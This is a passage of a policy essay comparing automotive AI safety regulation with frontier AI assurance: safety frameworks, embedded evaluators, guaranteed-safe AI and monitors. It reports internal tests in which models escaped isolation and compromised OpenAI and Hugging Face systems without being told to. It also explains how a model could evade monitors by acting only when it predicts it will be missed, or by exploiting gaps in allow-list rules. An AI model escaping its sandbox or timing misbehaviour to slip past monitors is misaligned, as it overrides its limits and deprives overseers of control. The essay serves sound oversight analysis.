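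The forum's draft material is clearer about networks that change after sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it states that regulated safety systems do not learn while in use and that retraining creates a new version. Engineers must validate and assess that version again and distribute it as a controlled update under UN Regulation 156. The EU's 2022 rules, however, leave room for continuous learning if the manufacturer documents the data processing. The UN approach suits formal methods better because retraining normally invalidates earlier proofs.

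### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise vehicles that can drive themselves "safely and legally", where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking a traffic rule. This is less strict than the temporal logic rules described earlier, which allow no breaches. The Act also requires a statement of safety principles that aims for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It leaves the detailed evidence requirements to later regulations. The government planned to put the whole system into effect in the second half of 2027.

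The United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. A manufacturer whose car meets the existing standards can certify it without showing the government any argument about its neural networks. If the car does not meet them, the manufacturer can apply for an exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new process in which the agency attaches operating conditions to an exemption and changes them as the technology develops. Companies must also report certain crashes. NHTSA has started work on performance requirements for automated driving and plans to replace guidance from 2017. It is also expected to consider adopting the Global Technical Regulation, or to explain to the UN why it cannot.

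China has begun with individual permits. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved the first two car models that may drive themselves under limited conditions, on certain roads in Chongqing and Beijing. A month later, China's representative told a UN working party that the country's regulation builds on the draft global text with more detailed provisions. These could leave manufacturers less freedom to choose their tests than the global text does.

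### How the law uses standards

The EU's 2022 rules cite several standards, but mostly to say what assessors must know or how manufacturers should manage simulation:

| Document | Where it appears | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | EU rules of 2022 | assessors must be competent in it; a method for ranking simulation tools derives from it |
| ISO/PAS 21448 (SOTIF) | EU rules of 2022 | assessors must be competent in it |
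| ISO 9001, on quality management | EU rules of 2022 | manufacturers must show how they apply it, or something similar, to simulation teams |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | EU rules of 2022 | binding on cybersecurity and software updates |
| ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | reading list of the UN group on AI | no legal effect |

ISO 26262's recommendation of formal verification therefore enters these EU rules only through the assessor's training. An assessor who knows the standard may ask about formal verification but cannot insist on it, because ISO 26262 accepts other methods. The rules also cite the Publicly Available Specification for SOTIF, which ISO had replaced with a full standard two months earlier.

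The summary of the reading list in GlobalAutoRegs includes about a dozen standards, but not ISO/IEC 24029-2, the standard on formal methods for neural networks.

### Open rules or hard judgements

Regulators have a good reason to avoid prescribing methods. NHTSA found that conditions fixed for a vehicle's whole life did not always promote safety, because automated driving changes too quickly. The AAMVA (2026), which represents American vehicle administrators, also supports the draft global regulation's emphasis on performance requirements over prescriptive ones.

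The history of formal methods supports this view. If a law in 2017 had required proofs of local robustness, carmakers could have used only networks with a few hundred neurons, and the proofs would have had little to do with whether a car stops for pedestrians.

But open rules leave the hardest decisions to the manufacturer and the assessor. Under the EU's 2022 rules, the manufacturer defines the operational design domain, sets the acceptance criteria and chooses the method of analysis. The authority checks whether the argument is "understandable and logical", but a wrong argument can also meet that test. The authority is not allowed to substitute its own judgement for the manufacturer's on whether the simulation team is competent. The rules do not require assessors to have any expertise in machine learning.

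The authority's own tests are a partial safeguard, since the manufacturer does not choose their parameters. They are most convincing for simple manoeuvres and least convincing for perception, where a few tests can easily miss rare mistakes. Assessors also have the least guidance on perception, because the rules set no error rate or data requirement for it.

Regulators could reduce this problem without prescribing a technique. They could require manufacturers to state how often each network misses a pedestrian or other road user, what data they used to measure this, and in which conditions the network fails. ISO/PAS 8800 already requires developers to report inputs for which an AI system does not meet its safety requirements. A legal duty to report these figures would let assessors question them, and manufacturers could still support them with either tests or proofs.

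## What the history implies for frontier AI assurance

Carmakers in Europe set many of their own safety criteria, but an authority can still refuse to approve a vehicle. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have more freedom. They write most of the rules for assessing their models and choose most of the outsiders who check the results.

### Safety frameworks and the EU code

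Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. These frameworks describe how a company will assess and reduce potentially catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what they can do. The tiers for loss of control, which it calls largely exploratory, are:

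| Tier | Ability to work | Ability to escape oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | completes multi-step tasks, but below expert level | deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
| 2 | broadly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks | reliably evades detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning |
| 3 | exceeds the best experts on most complex projects | monitors cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

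The tiers are a little like ASILs, but they reflect what a model can do rather than the danger if a function fails. OpenAI has to infer a model's capabilities from tests, which may not reveal all of them. It therefore treats a measured capability as a lower bound and makes the final decision by "holistic judgment". It also documents why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification.

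The EU's AI Act applies more directly to frontier AI models than to cars. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as voluntary. The European Commission says that the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Signatories must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they are exempt if the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

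### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new and unexpected complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

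A carmaker's safety case usually supports a vehicle's release, but a frontier model can do damage before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, although nobody had told them to target it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

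Anthropic publishes its arguments about risk in Risk Reports. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the automated AI research section of the February 2026 report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The review resembles an assessor's review of a safety case. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request such reviews and must approve the reviewers.

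### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on frontier companies to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, comparing them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so outsiders should examine the evidence and report their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team has six members and can use internal tools. Anthropic can require redactions, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that it has no veto over the team's conclusions.

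METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing. Carmakers also keep confidential analysis from the public, but the approval authority that inspects it can act on its findings.

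OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations taking part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in detail.

| Organisation | What it examines | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | six people for four months |
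| METR | misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | six weeks |
| Goodfire | the internal workings of models during training | mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The terms are better than a year earlier, when OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) stated that the company reviewed and approved outside testers' publications. OpenAI may now ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which access requests OpenAI refused. But Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", and it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short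 of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's offer.

Gyges (2026) is harsher about the original idea, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR itself disclosed the social ties and the fact that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees. The comparison with bank supervision is weakest on authority, because a bank cannot send its supervisor away.

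### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want stronger evidence than tests and arguments. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

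This is Rushby's formula for a formal claim on a much larger scale, with the world model as the assumptions. For the emergency brake, the world model would have to include the timer, the sensor, the brakes and the road. The specification could then forbid collisions instead of late commands. The proof could show only that the probability of a collision in the model stays below a stated limit.

ARIA, a British government research agency, based its Safeguarded AI programme on the same idea. The programme aimed to develop a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check the actions of other AI systems in particular applications, such as running an electricity grid. Engineers already describe a grid with voltages, loads and limits, so running one is closer to motion planning than to answering arbitrary questions.

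The main objection concerns the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the most worrying threats involve physical and social systems too complex to model rigorously, and that nobody could measure their starting conditions well enough. There is some support for this in robotics. Jansen, Kochenderfer and colleagues report in *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods Join Forces for Reliable Autonomy* that engineers often cannot derive a usable analytic model of a robot, for instance when it handles objects by touch.

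Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can be coarse, as long as it allows for everything that could happen. Pek's traffic predictions worked this way, but Pek also had to assume that other road users obeyed certain traffic rules. No comparable rules limit what people might do with a general model's answers, so the reply is more convincing for a power grid than for a chatbot.

### An open-ended task is harder to specify

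Frontier developers often compare themselves with other industries, as OpenAI does with aviation and nuclear power. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) discusses cars, among other machines with learned components, and calls UL 4600 a good example of the tools for developing safety cases. The comparisons below go further by applying the car industry's experience to general-purpose models, and they are inferences from the history of the car standards.

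In automotive AI, formal verification failed first at specification rather than proof, because nobody could define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The National Academies make the same point about recognising cars in images.

This problem is more severe for frontier models. Anthropic describes how Claude should behave in a public, plain-English specification called Claude's Constitution, and uses automated tests and studies of the model's internal workings to check whether Claude follows it. Proving that Claude follows it would need exact definitions of its principles. People nearly always agree on the right answer in cases involving pedestrians, even if they cannot write down the rule, but they may disagree about the right answer to a request for medical or political advice.

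A carmaker can also exclude difficult conditions, such as thick fog, from the operational design domain. The developer of a general model can prohibit some uses but cannot list all the tasks that people will give it.

The comparison is closer for AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers, because files, commands and network connections have exact descriptions. A rule for an isolated test environment might be:

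*For every connection c that the agent opens, the destination of c is on list L.*

Engineers can enforce a rule that the agent may connect only to computers on a list, and they don't need to define harm to do so. But if a listed computer has a security flaw, the agent could exploit it to reach other computers while still obeying the rule. The emergency brake's specification had a similar gap because it did not cover mud on the camera.

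A gap like this is more dangerous if a model searches for it. Mud blocks a car's camera by chance, but a model trying to reach a forbidden goal may find the one route the specification leaves open, even if that route would rarely come up by accident.

### Narrow proofs and separate monitors

Formal methods lasted longest in cars where engineers used them for narrow properties and for programs outside the neural network. Anthropic is doing something similar. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a project, originally called "provable inference", that attaches a kind of signature to a model's output so that others can verify which set of weights produced it. This could reveal that an attacker had secretly replaced or altered the model. By October 2026, a prototype was running on Anthropic's production systems. The company had also begun signing all its internal model traffic, and this had caught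 one harmless error.

The property is exact and useful, but a correctly signed answer can still be dangerous. Anthropic has since renamed the project "inference verification" because it believes methods other than proof can also provide enough assurance. The new name is more accurate than FOCETA's use of "verify" for testing.

Developers also rely heavily on monitors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring at OpenAI adds about 20% to computing costs. But unlike a car's pedestrian detector, a frontier model may try to evade its monitors.

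An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one task in 10,000, and a monitor catches 99% of a varied set of test cases. If the real cases resemble the test cases, one wrong action in a million tasks gets through:

*1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000*

If the model misbehaves only when it correctly predicts that the monitor will miss it, all of the wrong actions get through, and the rate is still one in 10,000. The 99% figure is accurate in both cases. Mobileye's calculation for two sensing systems also assumed independent errors, but heavy rain weakens both sensors only by chance, while a model could deliberately act when its monitor is weak. A frontier developer therefore has to test a monitor against models that are trying to evade it.

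This also supports using simple, exact monitors where possible. A program that blocks every connection to an unlisted computer does not depend on judging the model's intentions, and it may be small enough to prove correct. It cannot replace a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, because many harmful actions use only permitted connections.

### Voluntary methods without an approval authority

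ISO 26262 recommends formal verification at ASIL C and D, but a developer can omit it and still comply. Frontier AI companies can go further and rewrite their own safety policies. Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting one of its policies, the Preparedness Framework, after a model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. Revising a policy at that point may be reasonable, since new capabilities can expose its weaknesses. But a carmaker that finds a type-approval rule inconvenient has to persuade someone else to change it.

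Anthropic's record suggests that the wording of a voluntary goal also matters. One goal was to build an internal system that found ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme. Anthropic tested its automated system on eight questions and three generations of safeguards against biological weapons. In all 24 combinations, the system matched or beat the best human submission, and it took one or two days instead of weeks or months. Anthropic met the goal almost three months early.

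Anthropic also had a goal to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments about alignment, that is, to attack them in search of errors. In October 2026 it retired the broader goal that included this one, saying it had done such tests but less extensively than intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the Constitution, because the checks had found nothing that existing reviews missed. That is a sensible reason to drop a check, but if problems are rare, a few clean samples are little evidence that the check is unnecessary.

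Ladkin's advice on IEC 61508 also applies to frontier AI. A standard that only recommended formal methods would probably achieve little, because developers could skip them or apply them to something trivial. A more useful standard would require a particular result, such as a proof that the software isolating a test environment enforces its list of permitted connections. An assessor could then check whether the proof exists.

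Frontier AI is moving towards binding rules, which may weaken the comparison with voluntary standards. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet a Californian law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. But car law shows that a binding rule may still let the company choose what evidence to provide.

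### Counting failures and judging arguments

When engineers could not specify or prove enough about driverless cars, they turned to safety cases and independent assessors. Frontier developers are doing the same. Apollo will assess four claims about OpenAI's models: training did not encourage them to subvert their developers' oversight, strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, it has not occurred during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. In a safety case, these four claims could support a single claim that the models are not secretly working against OpenAI.

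Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims, and says that many of its principles come from auditing in other high-stakes industries. Looking for evidence against a claim could prevent the kind of mistake made in the Nimrod safety case.

But assessors of frontier AI have much less data on the failures that matter most. Waymo can compare its cars' injury rate with that of human drivers, but nobody can measure the rate of AI catastrophes in the same way. By the formula used for SOTIF, the 95% upper bound on a failure rate after a time *T* without a failure is about 3/*T*. Suppose a developer uses a model for six months without a catastrophe:

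*λ ≈ 3 / 0.5 years = 6 per year*

This record would rule out only rates above about six catastrophes a year. Showing that the rate is below one every ten years would take 30 years without a catastrophe, and the developer will have replaced the model long before then. Results from earlier models can help only if the developer can argue that the new model is similar enough. The code of practice's exemption for "similarly safe" models has the same difficulty, because a new model might match an older one on benchmarks but be better at hiding misbehaviour.

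Developers could instead count more frequent events, such as attempts to get around a restriction, much as UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators. But the number of detected attempts could fall either because models make fewer attempts or because they get better at avoiding detection. This ambiguity doesn't arise when counting how often a car comes too close to a cyclist, because the car doesn't learn to hide those events from its sensors.

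The assessors' judgement therefore matters more than in the car industry, but they have less power. Those working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can publish criticism but, unlike a European approval authority, cannot stop a release. The right to publish is still valuable because customers, governments and competitors can respond to a bad report, though it is less valuable when readers cannot see the evidence.

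The most useful precedent from car law may be the EU's audits of carmakers' safety management. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took a comparable approach when it assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An assessment of a company's monitoring and incident response can remain useful after the company replaces its model, as long as the new model is not too capable for the existing safeguards.

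### What cheaper proofs change

For most of this history, formal proof was slow work that few specialists could do. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of major theorems, so some proofs that once took too much specialist time for ordinary engineering may become routine. Jansen and colleagues describe AI as both a subject of formal methods and a tool for them. Vibecheck, whose developers used an AI coding tool, is an early example in neural network verification.

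Machine-checked proofs are especially useful if nobody can fully trust the AI that wrote them, because a small, separate program checks every step. The same kind of check would catch wrong answers from neural network verification tools.

Conventional software around a model is most likely to benefit early, because its tasks are much easier to specify than the model's. It includes the programs that isolate the model, control its access to data and sign its outputs. In the car industry, verifying the code of the motion planning software, as Pek proposed, would now be far cheaper.

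Proofs about frontier models themselves are less certain to follow. The National Academies reported in 2025 that formal methods for robustness did not scale to large networks. AI may find better methods, but even those could not prove that a model has a property it lacks, and a large model trained on examples may have few exact properties that matter for safety.

As proofs become easier to produce, it also becomes more important to read the theorem being proved. Under the first version of the braking rule, a proof checker would have accepted a program that brakes all the time. If an AI system writes the specification as well as the proof, it may leave a similar gap by mistake or on purpose. The checker confirms only that the proof establishes the theorem, so people still have to decide whether the theorem describes what they want.
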